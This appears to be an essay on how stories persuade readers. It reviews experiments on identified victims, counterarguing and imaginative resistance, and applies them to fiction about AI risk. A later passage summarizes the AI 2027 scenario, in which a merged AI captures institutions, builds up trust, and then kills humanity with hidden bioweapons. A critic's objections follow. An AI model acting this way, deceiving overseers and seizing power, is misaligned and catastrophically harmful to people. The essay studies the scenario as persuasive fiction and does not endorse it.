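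But the effect was also missing in an experiment where people could name much larger sums. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, asked 984 Americans to imagine buying Christmas presents for 20 poor children. People said they would give an average of $64 with a photograph of one child and $73 without it, which was not a significant difference. In another of their experiments, a personal letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer produced stronger feelings than a description of a hospital's work, but lower donations, which were also hypothetical. Bekkers points to a 2025 study by Meier in which real online donations contradicted the idea that people help less as the number of victims grows. This is stronger evidence against an advantage for single victims than against one for identified victims.

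Identifying a victim may still slightly increase actual donations in some circumstances. However, the original experiments with real money were small, and there is little reason to expect the doubling seen with Rokia to occur generally.

### Stories about AI risks

Feeling more or giving more is different from believing that a danger is greater. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study that comes closer to measuring that belief. Tabi Ward led the study as her honours thesis. She and her collaborators wrote short stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to show the scope of the problem. They asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia how concerned they were about AI risks before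 and after reading one story.

Every story raised concern, but concern was 0.06 points lower after a statistical story than after one about an individual (p = 0.016). In a sample of this size, that p-value corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.1 standard deviations, so this effect is small as well.

The team used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. About 0.04 of the 0.06 points passed through how vivid readers found the story, and almost none through how controllable the risk seemed. The remaining 0.02 was not statistically significant, so the team concluded that vividness fully explained the effect. But they randomized only the type of victim, so the link between vividness and concern is open to the same doubt as the correlations between absorption and belief.

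A figure caption in the post gives the opposite result, that stories about identifiable victims seemed less vivid. The caption is almost certainly a mistake. It codes identifiable victims as 0 and statistical victims as 1, while the text uses 1 and 2, but this can't explain the reversal because statistical victims have the higher number in both. The mediation effect, which was negative, is the change in vividness from an identifiable to a statistical victim multiplied by the change in concern for each extra point of vividness. If statistical stories were less vivid, as the text implies, then more vivid stories went with more concern. If the caption were right, more vivid stories would have gone with less concern, and the advice in the post's title would be backwards.

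In an EA Forum comment on *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a reader objected that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also learn something true. The study did not measure whether people's estimates of the danger became more accurate.

### What one case can show

A true story about a victim can establish that a harm occurs. If a medicine has caused liver failure in one patient, that case disproves the claim that it never does. The story can also show what the harm is like for the person who suffers it. It usually provides little evidence about how often the harm happens, because of how the storyteller found the case.

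Suppose a million people take the medicine and a reader wants to know whether it harms 1 in 100 of them or 1 in 100,000. If it harms a fraction p of patients, the chance of finding at least one harmed patient among n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how strongly finding a victim favors the higher rate.

| Patients searched | Chance of a victim if 1 in 100 | Chance of a victim if 1 in 100,000 | Likelihood ratio |
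|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1% | About 100 |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.9% | 1.0 |

The story of a woman harmed by the medicine is strong evidence for the higher rate if a doctor picked her at random, but no evidence about the rate if a journalist found her by searching all million patients, even though her photograph and her suffering are the same. Readers seldom know how many people a journalist or a charity passed over. Further cases help because they set a minimum for the number of people harmed. Five hundred confirmed victims would be very hard to reconcile with the lower rate, at which the medicine harms about ten people in the million.

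If a reader who trusts drug companies and one who thinks they are corrupt agree that the medicine caused the liver failure in a well-documented case, both can learn from it that the medicine can cause harm. They may still disagree about how often it does, because the first suspects that the journalist searched hard for a victim and the second suspects that the company hid thousands more. A second moving story won't settle that disagreement, but counting the patients and the victims might.

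A writer can give statistics along with a victim's story. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether language models can find passages that may bias news readers, gives the example of Emma, a seven-year-old who loved football and drawing and died of a preventable disease. It classes her story as a trigger for bias when it appears alone, but not when the article adds that the disease kills about 4,000 children a year in the region. With both, readers learn how common such deaths are and what kind of death the figure counts. *BAIT* also assumes that a named victim has a far stronger effect than statistics, which the failed replications give reason to doubt.

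Most of Ward's stories came from news reports, so a reader who thought that chatbots never hurt anyone could learn otherwise from one of them. The story that readers found most compelling was about a hypothetical future victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, so it could not show even that such attacks happen.

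## Stories told to people who disagree with their message

A reader with no opinion about how common stabbings are has little reason to resist a story that makes them seem frequent. But someone who has long opposed the death penalty usually has objections ready when she meets the other side's case. Psychologists use the term "counterarguing" for silently raising such objections while reading or watching. Many think that stories persuade opponents largely by reducing counterarguing. If so, stories may persuade people whom arguments cannot, though this is a doubtful benefit if the objections were good.

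### Two models of resistance

The first model comes from Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*. It covers dramas meant partly to teach, such as soap operas that promote safe sex. They proposed that a drama interrupts the careful weighing of arguments in Petty and Cacioppo's model. A viewer who wants to know what will happen to the characters has little attention left for objections, even if the drama's implied message contradicts her attitudes. They also expected her earlier involvement in the topic to matter less than usual. Supporters and opponents should therefore respond more alike to a drama than to a speech.

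Emily Moyer-Gusé (2008), in *Toward a Theory of Entertainment Persuasion*, treats counterarguing as one of several kinds of resistance and argues that different features of a story reduce each kind. Viewers should feel less reactance, the urge to push back when told what to think, when they don't notice that a drama is meant to persuade them, or when the message comes from a character they have come to like as a friend. The feeling that "it won't happen to me" may weaken when a character much like the viewer falls ill. People also avoid messages they expect to dislike, and an enjoyable drama can hold viewers who would have switched off a documentary on the same subject. She agrees with Slater and Rouner that absorption should reduce counterarguing, and adds that identifying with a character should too.

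Moyer-Gusé and Nabi (2010) tested both models on 367 undergraduates, who watched either a television drama or a non-narrative program about teenage pregnancy. The drama seemed less like an attempt to persuade, and viewers who felt friendly toward its characters showed less reactance. Viewers who identified with the characters raised fewer objections, but more absorbed viewers raised more, the opposite of what both models predict.

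### How much stories reduce objections

*Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) combined nine experiments that compared stories with non-narrative messages. Stories produced less resistance overall, with a correlation of −0.107, or about 0.21 standard deviations. For counterarguing alone, the correlation was −0.13, as Xu and colleagues report. This difference is modest, and means that about 60% of people who read a story would raise fewer objections than the average person who read an argument.

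Ratcliff and Sun also combined 25 studies of how resistance varies with engagement, which covers both absorption and identification. People who were more engaged resisted less, with a correlation of −0.131. As with absorption and agreement, the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

Some results also run counter to the average. In their childcare experiments, Xu and colleagues measured counterarguing on a scale from 1 to 7. The story produced more of it than the argument did in the national sample (3.05 against 2.83), and the gap was larger among state legislators (3.45 against 2.93). Only the volunteers from the research website raised slightly fewer objections to the story, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The story also made legislators less willing to work for the policies. This drop seems to have come from Republicans who had opposed the policies beforehand.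 Every state was debating some childcare policy at the time, so these legislators probably had their arguments prepared.

Suppressed counterarguing can hardly explain why the story nevertheless won over opponents in the national sample.

Another problem is that the counterarguing questions may largely measure disagreement with the policies. Answers to them correlated with opposition at 0.66 in the national sample, 0.72 among the volunteers and 0.88 among legislators. A legislator who dislikes childcare subsidies will probably report disputing the message even if she thought of no objections to it. If so, a drop in reported counterarguing after a story may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

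### A crime drama and the death penalty

In *Television Dramas and Support for Controversial Public Policies*, Slater, Rouner and Long (2006) tested more directly whether a drama can sway viewers despite their ideology. They asked 178 American students how liberal or conservative they were, then randomly assigned each to watch one of two television dramas. The first was an episode of *Law & Order* about the brutal murder of a woman. New York prosecutors keep the case, although another state could probably have had the killer executed, and the victim's mother wants the harshest punishment. The second followed Edith, an elderly woman whose partner of several decades dies. The hospital keeps Edith from her partner's bedside, and the partner's nephew forces her out of their home. All students answered questions about both the death penalty and gay rights, so each group served as a control for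 the other.

The crime drama made viewers more willing to sign a petition or vote for a candidate in favor of the death penalty. On a scale from 1 to 11, their willingness averaged 6.36, compared with 5.26 among viewers of Edith's story, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Among viewers of Edith's story, more liberal students supported the death penalty less (coefficient −0.42). Among viewers of the crime drama, this relationship disappeared.

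Edith's story did not increase support for gay marriage and partnership rights, which averaged 6.98 among its viewers and 7.10 in the other group. The researchers wrote that the story "failed to do more than preach to the converted". Liberal viewers identified with Edith more and found her story more realistic than conservative viewers did.

Suppressed counterarguing cannot explain the difference between the two dramas, because the students wrote down very few objections to either. Of their comments on the crime drama's theme, 12 opposed its message and 259 agreed with it. For Edith's story, 17 opposed the message and 346 agreed. Slater and colleagues did not compare the dramas with an open argument, so it isn't clear that the students would have objected more to an argument than to a story.

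They suggest that the crime drama let liberals see the issue differently, as a matter of protecting women from violence. Consistent with this, students who were more liberal gave less importance to a safe, crime-free society after watching Edith's story, but more importance to it after watching the crime drama. If the drama had only silenced objections, the relationship should have flattened instead of reversing. But the two dramas differed in many ways, and opinions on gay marriage may have been too firm for any single program to shift. Brooks (2023), in *Engaging Contentious Issues through Narrative Persuasion*, likewise finds the evidence that stories persuade less consistent on controversial issues.

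### Respect, norms and factual beliefs

People can come to like or treat their opponents better without agreeing with them about anything. Experiments with divided audiences have mostly found changes of this kind.

In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) studied a radio soap opera in Rwanda, where memories of the 1994 genocide were still fresh. It was about two fictional communities in conflict and carried messages about prejudice, violence and trauma. She randomly assigned about a dozen communities, including some of genocide survivors and some of prisoners, to listen in groups for a year to either this reconciliation drama or one about health. By the end, the reconciliation groups had changed their view of what was normal or acceptable in their community, for instance on marriage between groups and open disagreement. When each group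 received a stereo and a set of tapes to share, the reconciliation groups more often discussed how to manage them together, while the health groups tended to leave it to a local official. But the reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs about its messages.

People listened together, and Paluck thinks their discussions played a part. Someone who hears her neighbors cheer for a couple from opposing villages learns something about her neighbors. So the listeners may have had good evidence for their new beliefs about norms, though it came from the audience as much as from the plot. Because there were so few communities, some of the difference in results could also be due to how the communities already differed.

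*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. The experiments tested attitudes to unauthorized immigrants and transgender people. In the first, arguments alone had no detectable effect on views about immigrants. When canvassers had the same conversations but also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging, hostile attitudes, including opposition to policies that would help immigrants, fell by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. That is enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above about 53% of it. The effect is much smaller than the crime drama's, but it was found in ordinary voters and lasted for months, whereas Slater and colleagues questioned students just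 after the drama ended.

The canvassers' respectful listening may have mattered as much as their stories. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), Kalla and Broockman tried to separate the effects of the different strategies and found the best support for "perspective-getting", hearing what a member of the other group has been through.

In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Emily Kubin and colleagues (2021) found across 15 studies that people on both the left and the right respected opponents who based their views on personal experience more than those who cited facts. Most people had expected facts to work better. The studies included survey experiments, conversations about guns, comments on YouTube videos about abortion, and 137 interview transcripts from Fox News and CNN. Experiences of harm worked best, apparently because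 they made the opponent seem more rational. For example, it is easy to understand why a woman whose brother was shot might want stricter gun laws.

This increase in respect can be reasonable. If I thought people wanted gun control only because they despised gun owners, the woman's story would prove me wrong about at least one of them. It is much weaker evidence about whether stricter laws would reduce shootings. Kubin and colleagues also found that, in moral disagreements, people doubted personal experiences less than they doubted facts. That makes sense if the question is whether the woman is sincere, but a national count of shootings is usually better evidence of the effects of gun laws than her experience is.

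### When opponents think the story is on their side

People may also offer no resistance to a story because they have not noticed that it opposes their views. The American sitcom *All in the Family*, first broadcast in 1971, made fun of Archie Bunker, a bigoted working-class man who argues constantly with his liberal son-in-law, Mike. Its producer, Norman Lear, hoped to make prejudice look ridiculous. For *Archie Bunker's Bigotry* (1974), Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach questioned 237 teenagers in Illinois and 130 adults in Ontario about the show. Prejudiced and unprejudiced viewers enjoyed it about equally, but the more prejudiced were more likely to admire Archie and to think that he made better sense than Mike.

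Vidmar and Rokeach only surveyed people who had already seen the show, so they could not tell whether it made anyone more prejudiced. But their result shows why a lack of counterarguing is hard to interpret. A viewer who thinks Archie won the argument has nothing to object to. She may be absorbed, amused and fond of the characters, which according to both models should make her easy to persuade, and still feel that the show confirmed the view its writers wanted to mock.

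### What researchers have measured on AI risk

The largest experiments on messages about AI risk used news headlines rather than stories. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi call these messages narratives, meaning general accounts of what AI might do, which need not have characters or a plot. On a scale from 1 to 5, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31, which was not significant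 after a correction for testing multiple hypotheses. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. These results are averages across all participants, so skeptics may have responded differently.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated again. In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, so the ratings don't reliably show whether they weighed the arguments at all.

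In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates tended to rise. Many readers may therefore think of few objections themselves but take them seriously when someone else supplies them. Seeing any list of objections, good or bad, may also have been enough to make the argument look weak.

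*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 attendees answered the same questions before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk about a book he had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. The event tested a talk and discussion rather than a story, and the attendees as a group were already concerned. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unimpeded, was 50%. Afterwards, the median was 70%, while the average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the change came from people who were newer to the subject.

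| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The results don't show that the experts were closed-minded, because someone who has already taken an argument into account should not raise her estimate each time she hears it again. The experts may also have had better objections, though only two of them changed their estimates at all. There was no control group, and some people may have given higher answers because they had just listened to a speaker who wanted them to.

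The closest thing to a test of a scenario on skeptics is Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 people with experience in AI. Before reading anything, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI were overstated. Field then randomly assigned each participant one of four texts. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future. Another was an ordinary magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but none of the texts had a significant effect. When asked what was wrong with the reading, one participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests that the reading had not suppressed that person's counterarguing.

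Field takes the small shifts as a sign that the experts held robust, distinct worldviews, but his sample was too small to show this. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Groups of that size can reliably reveal only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. That threshold is more than three times the average effect of stories in Rahmani and colleagues' review, so the excerpt could have moved skeptics as much as a typical story does and still have produced Field's result.

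Other researchers have used real stories about AI but measured something else. Ward's stories about victims raised concern in a general audience. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), legislators were as likely to engage with an email containing a story about AI as with one offering expert information. Engaging meant clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar, which shows interest rather than agreement. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, about half of 42 members of a LessWrong chat group imagined a crisis in which China makes an AI breakthrough before estimating the chances that the United States and China would cooperate. The scenario was short and about rivalry between countries, and the readers came from a community that already worries about AI.

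No published experiment appears to have tested whether a full story of an AI takeover, such as *AI 2027*, changes skeptics' estimates. Any prediction that such a story would persuade skeptics or harden their views is an extrapolation from studies that used childcare and crime dramas.

### Removing a bias or disabling scrutiny

If a story lowers a reader's resistance to a message she disagrees with, then on one reading it helps her judge the message more fairly, by removing a bias towards finding fault with views she doesn't share. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) found good evidence of such a bias in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They gave 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against, two studies on whether it deters murder. Students tended to find fault with whichever study went against their view, even though the researchers had swapped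 the studies' methods between participants.

On the other interpretation, the story stops the reader from scrutinizing claims, so she accepts bad ones along with good ones. In an invented example that illustrates the difference, a reader meets 200 claims that conflict with her views, half of them true and half false.

| Reader | True claims she rejects | False claims she rejects | Total rejected | Likelihood ratio of her acceptance |
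|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 150 | 40/10 = 4 |
| With less bias | 20 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 110 | 80/10 = 8 |
| With less scrutiny | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 110 | 60/30 = 2 |

The last column divides the share of true claims she accepts by the share of false claims she accepts. With less bias, this ratio doubles, so her accepting a claim becomes a better sign that it is true. The ratio halves when she applies less scrutiny. She still makes 70 mistakes in that case, but more of them are false beliefs and fewer are truths she has missed. Both changes lead her to reject 40 fewer claims, so an experimenter who only counts objections can't tell which one occurred.

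To find out, researchers would have to give opponents stories with true messages and stories with false ones, and check whether a drop in counterarguing helps both equally. None of the experiments with opposed audiences did this. The studies of false facts in fiction come closest, and they support the second reading, since readers repeated errors they had earlier known to be wrong. But those errors concerned minor details that nobody had strong feelings about, so there was little bias for a story to remove.

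The answer probably also depends on which kind of resistance a story lowers. People who stop avoiding a subject get more evidence about it, which usually helps unless all of it comes from one side. Seeing a similar character catch an illness corrects a reader who believes she can't get it, but misleads one who already overestimates the danger. Reactance is harder to judge. A reader's annoyance at a preachy writer has no bearing on whether the writer is right, but knowing that the writer wants to persuade her is useful because it bears on how the writer chose the events. If the writer of a drama avoids reactance by hiding its purpose, viewers lose that information.

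Writers do not have to hide a story's message. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people wrote personal stories about policy risks with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them the general scenario in advance, and they could refuse any of the system's suggestions. The risks still felt closer to them afterward, but whether their support for policies changed depended on the subject. The paper acknowledges that someone else could use the same system without the disclosure.

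When a story reduces counterarguing, whether it has given the reader a reason to change his mind depends largely on whether it answered his objection or only distracted him from it. Suppose Karl believes that an AI could never hurt many people because it has no body. *AI 2027* describes a government that builds robots for its AI because the government is afraid of losing to China. Karl can ask himself whether a government would do that, and if he thinks it might, he has a reason to drop his objection. Suppose instead that he doubts an AI would ever want power, and he reads a thriller in which an AI wants power but the book never explains why. He may not think of his doubt while reading, but the book has given him no reason to drop it.

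## Imaginative resistance when a story conflicts with the reader's beliefs

Imaginative resistance is a reader's failure or refusal to imagine something a story says, or to accept it as true in the story. It differs from silently objecting to a story, because a reader who objects has usually imagined what she is objecting to. Philosophers first discussed imaginative resistance in connection with repugnant moral claims, but a skeptic can have much the same trouble with an account of machines killing everyone on Earth.

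According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, Kendall Walton credits David Hume with first noticing the phenomenon. Hume wrote in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste" that he had no difficulty with old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring or poets are wrong about how the world works. But he could not enjoy a poem that described vicious behavior without condemning it. "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments," he wrote.

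Walton's 1994 example is a line about a mother who has killed her baby: "Giselda did the right thing; after all, it was a girl." Readers accept the narrator's word that Giselda killed her daughter, but not that she was right to do it. An author can make mice talk in a story just by writing that they do, but apparently can't make infanticide right in the same way.

### Four reactions to one line

Brian Weatherson's *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (2004) describes a story in which Jack and Jill stand arguing in the fast lane of a highway. A driver named Craig blames them for the traffic jam and shoots them both, and the narrator concludes, "So Craig did the right thing". Weatherson separates four reactions to this line. Readers have trouble imagining that Craig did right. They don't accept it as true in the story, even though an author's word normally settles what is true there. They find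 the line jarring, and it seems to make the story worse. Tamar Gendler calls the jolt a "doubling of the narrator". The reader begins to hear the narrator as a person with opinions rather than a voice reporting events, and wants to reply, "That's what you think".

Imagining something is different from accepting that it is true in a story, and a reader can do either without the other. Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014) illustrate this with Oedipus in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*. Someone who looks up the plot online accepts that Oedipus discovers he has married his mother, but may not imagine it. Someone watching the play may imagine that he never finds out, while knowing that in the play he does. Similarly, a skeptic can accept that the AI wins in the story *AI 2027* and still be unable to imagine how.

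### Unable or unwilling

Walton thinks readers of the Giselda story can't imagine what the narrator tells them. Whether an act is right depends on other facts about it, such as whom it hurts and why, and people can't imagine it depending on those facts in a very different way than they believe it does. Weatherson extends the idea beyond morality. He argues that some claims are true only because of more basic facts, and that once a story has supplied those facts, its author can't add a claim they don't support. In the story about Craig, for example, readers know exactly why he fired, and nothing in the story could make it right.

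Gendler objected in 2000 that people can imagine impossible things. In her story "The Tower of Goldbach", twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven, and she thinks readers manage to imagine this by attending to one part of the story at a time. If they can, impossibility alone can't explain why they balk at the claim that Giselda did right. Walton replied that this misdescribes his view, and Kathleen Stock denies that readers really imagine the contradiction. Stock also objects, on different grounds, that if Giselda lives in a town where every girl ends up in unspeakable slavery, readers can begin to see how someone might think she did right. Weatherson answers that so short a story implies "that's all", so readers should assume there is no such town. Even so, Stock's example shows that extra detail can sometimes remove the resistance.

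Gendler first argued that readers resist because they are unwilling to imagine such claims. Readers import facts into a realistic novel, such as the weather in San Francisco, and export others from it, such as the symptoms of a thyroid disease. When a narrator approves of infanticide, the reader suspects that the author wants her to export the approval, so she refuses to imagine that infanticide is right. This explains why she won't imagine the claim better than it explains why the claim isn't true in the story. Critics accused Gendler of conflating the two questions, and in 2006 she revised her account to give less weight to what readers want. Readers also resist claims that don't threaten to corrupt them. In Walton's example, an author tells a feeble knock-knock joke and adds that it is hilarious, but saying so doesn't make the joke funny.

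Stear (2015), in *Imaginative and Fictionality Failure*, points out that the word "resistance" already suggests unwillingness, when the dispute is over whether readers are unwilling or unable to imagine something. Hume says both that he cannot enter into the sentiments and that he should not, and both kinds of reaction probably occur. The difference matters if resistance counts as evidence, because an inability to imagine something may indicate that it makes no sense, whereas a refusal shows only what the reader wants to avoid.

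A reader can also fail to resist a story because she never thinks to question it. In *My Side of the Mountain*, a children's novel from 1959, fourteen-year-old Sam runs away from New York to live in a hollow tree. After several months his father finds him, is impressed, and goes home the next day. The philosopher Bradford Skow says he saw nothing wrong with this when he first read the book, though many readers would call it bad parenting if they stopped to think. He concludes that readers resist a story's moral judgment only when they are wondering whether it is correct. An absorbed reader has little reason to wonder, so reading a takeover story easily is poor evidence that its events could happen.

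### How genre changes what readers accept

Some philosophers suspect that resistance comes from artificial one-line examples. Liao and colleagues wrote two short stories to test this. In the first, written in the style of a Greek myth, Hippolytos tricks Larisa into eating a mint leaf that binds her to him for eternity, and Zeus declares that he acted justly. The readers were 107 students at the University of Michigan. Those who disagreed more strongly with Zeus found it harder to imagine that the trick was all right (a correlation of 0.39) and were less willing to accept that it was right in the story (0.50). Liao and colleagues also asked 33 of the students how well they knew Greek mythology. Those who knew it better found the trick easier to imagine as all right (0.54) and to accept as right in the story (0.52).

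In the second experiment, 30 people each read two versions of a story in which a mother hands over her newborn daughter for sacrifice. One version was presented as part of a police drama set in Texas in 2010, where a preacher says that God wants the child's death to bring back the light. The other was presented as an Aztec creation myth, in which a high priest says that the gods want it to renew the sun. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated their agreement that the mother did the right thing at an average of 3.03 for the police drama and 4.17 for the myth. For both stories, they agreed that the mother *believed* she was doing right (5.60 and 5.93), so they were distinguishing her opinion from the truth.

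Liao and colleagues conclude that readers expect different moral rules in different genres. But the average for the myth was barely above the midpoint, and the result has another explanation. Readers of a myth may assume that the gods exist and that the sun will stay dark without a sacrifice, in which case the mother saves everyone, while readers of a police drama will assume that the preacher is deluded and the baby dies for nothing. They could apply the same moral standard to both mothers and still judge them differently, because the genre changed the facts they filled in.

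Liao (2016), in *Imaginative Resistance, Narrative Engagement, Genre*, argues that by default real-world norms limit what readers imagine, but that a genre's conventions can lift those limits. The genre of *AI 2027* is unclear. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described it as "rigorously researched science fiction". A reader who takes it as science fiction may accept an AI with almost any power, as she would accept a spaceship that exceeds the speed of light. If she takes it as a forecast, she will want to know how the AI gets materials such as steel. A lack of resistance from someone reading it as science fiction is therefore little evidence that the story is plausible.

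### Resistance to facts

Readers also resist claims that have nothing to do with morality. Stephen Yablo's example is a maple leaf with five fingers that the narrator calls oval. Weatherson describes a story in which Don Quixote's favorite piece of furniture is a television that is in every way like an ordinary knife. An author cannot make a knife into a television by calling it one, because a television has to do certain things and this object does none of them. Similarly, "The AI took over" has to be true because of other facts, such as who controls the factories and whom the soldiers obey.

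Kim, Kneer and Stuart, in *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, tested whether readers resist value judgments more than strange facts. Each of 845 Americans read one of six scenarios, three with an evaluative claim (about morality, humor or beauty) and three with a factual claim. In one, the only surviving work by Picasso's greatest student is a canvas painted entirely in the yellow of the McDonald's arches. Some participants read that it was "somewhat beautiful", and others that it was one of the most beautiful works ever made. Participants rated how unusual the claim was, how different from ours a world where it was true would be, and how surprised they would be to learn that it was true. Kim and colleagues averaged these ratings into a "weirdness" score.

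The table shows average resistance on a scale from 1 to 7, and the share of variation between readers that weirdness and the type of claim could account for.

| Question | Evaluative claims | Factual claims | Due to weirdness | Added by type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true in the story? | 4.48 | 2.89 | 6.1% | 13.2% |
| How hard is it to imagine? | 4.56 | 3.95 | 27.0% | 1.9% |
| Is it possible to imagine? | 3.91 | 3.25 | 24.2% | 2.6% |

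Readers found a claim harder to imagine mostly when it seemed weird to them, and it made hardly any difference whether the claim was about values or facts. But they were much more willing to accept a strange fact as true in the story than a strange value judgment. With only three scenarios of each type, the particular examples may explain some of this difference. Weirdness also overlaps with the difficulty of imagining that it is supposed to predict, since a person who can't imagine something will probably call it surprising.

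If the pattern holds for longer stories, readers will accept that unlikely events happen in a story because the author says so, but they may be unable to imagine them. Because weirdness depends on what each reader is used to, a passage that is easy for one person to imagine may be hard for another with a different worldview. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may also refuse to imagine factual claims they fear could corrupt their beliefs, such as the claim that refugees have come to their country to damage it.

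Readers usually accept an author's premises more easily than her claims about what would follow from them. Stock argues that resistance arises when an author invites readers to work out what would be true if the events were real, and they reject the answer. Someone can accept while reading that a company has built an AI smarter than any human, but resist when, five years later in the story, that AI has killed everyone.

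### Filling in what a story leaves unsaid

No author writes down everything that is true in a story. Arthur Conan Doyle didn't need to mention Sherlock Holmes's kidneys for readers to assume that he has them. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, gives two rules for filling such gaps. Both start from the possible worlds where the story is true and someone tells it as known fact. Under the real-world rule, a further claim is true in the story if it is true in whichever of these worlds differ least from our own. The community rule instead uses the worlds that differ least from the world as the author's community believed it to be.

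Suppose a seventeenth-century villager writes a tale in which an old woman curses a neighbor's cow, and the cow dies the next day. Under the real-world rule, the death is a coincidence, because curses don't work in our world and nothing in the tale requires one to. Under the community rule, the curse killed the cow, because the villagers believed in curses. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the story is about bad luck or witchcraft.

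Readers can't consult the real world directly, so they apply the real-world rule using their own beliefs about the world. *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, by Badura and Berto, treats truth in fiction as a make-believe revision of background beliefs in light of what the story says. It adds impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones so that the theory can cover stories that contradict themselves. On this approach, two people who start from different beliefs can make the same changes and end up with different stories.

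Near the end of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1, a merger of the American and Chinese systems, covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread quietly until almost everyone is infected, and then a chemical spray triggers them. Karl, a reader who thinks a takeover very unlikely, imagines people the story doesn't mention. A port inspector reports an odd shipment, a general keeps some of his forces off the network, and a laboratory finds an unknown virus in a routine blood sample. Kokotajlo and colleagues think such people would not save anyone. They write that most humans would not resist, because "the political institutions are too thoroughly captured", and that trust in the AI grows with every week that passes without treachery. In their scenario, the inspector's report would presumably go to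 an official who asks Consensus-1 how to interpret it.

Karl can't simply decide that the inspector prevents the disaster, because the weapons work in every world where the story is known fact. He has to suppose that something stopped the inspector, the general and the laboratory, which he thinks would take a long run of bad luck or powers that nobody has described. Kokotajlo and colleagues need to suppose much less. They wrote about the likely result of trusting such a system, which Karl reads as a freak disaster.

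He could instead use the community rule and fill the story's gaps with what forecasters like Kokotajlo believe. The story would then make sense to him, but mainly as a record of their beliefs. To find out whether a takeover could happen, he has to ask what the world is really like, and he and the forecasters disagree about that.

### Kaveh's objection

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) balks at the extinction in *AI 2027*. Shahin Kaveh is a physicist who also writes hard science fiction, a genre that requires the science to work. He has always assumed that machines could become better than the best humans, but he finds it unrealistic that they would kill nearly everyone within the foreseeable future. In his experience, writers of extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then kill humanity in "two or three vague paragraphs".

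Kaveh thinks these writers treat the physical world like a computer to hack. They assume that a superintelligence could copy global supply chains overnight, or secretly prepare a simultaneous worldwide attack. Moving enough material to build a machine civilization takes a long time, however clever the planner. Because friction and material shortages don't slow down a chess player, Kaveh also rejects the argument, sometimes made by people who worry about AI, that humans would lose to a superintelligence just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him.

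The comparison is weaker than it looks even in chess, because a grandmaster who starts without most of her pieces can lose to an ordinary player. Whether the more intelligent side wins also depends on each side's resources. *AI 2027* partly answers this by giving the AI plenty of resources. Governments help it build robots, so it does not need to copy the world's supply chains overnight or hide most of its factories. Kaveh's point about detection is harder to answer, because the story doesn't explain how a dozen new pathogens could infect almost everyone without any doctor becoming suspicious, even in countries whose governments trust their AI.

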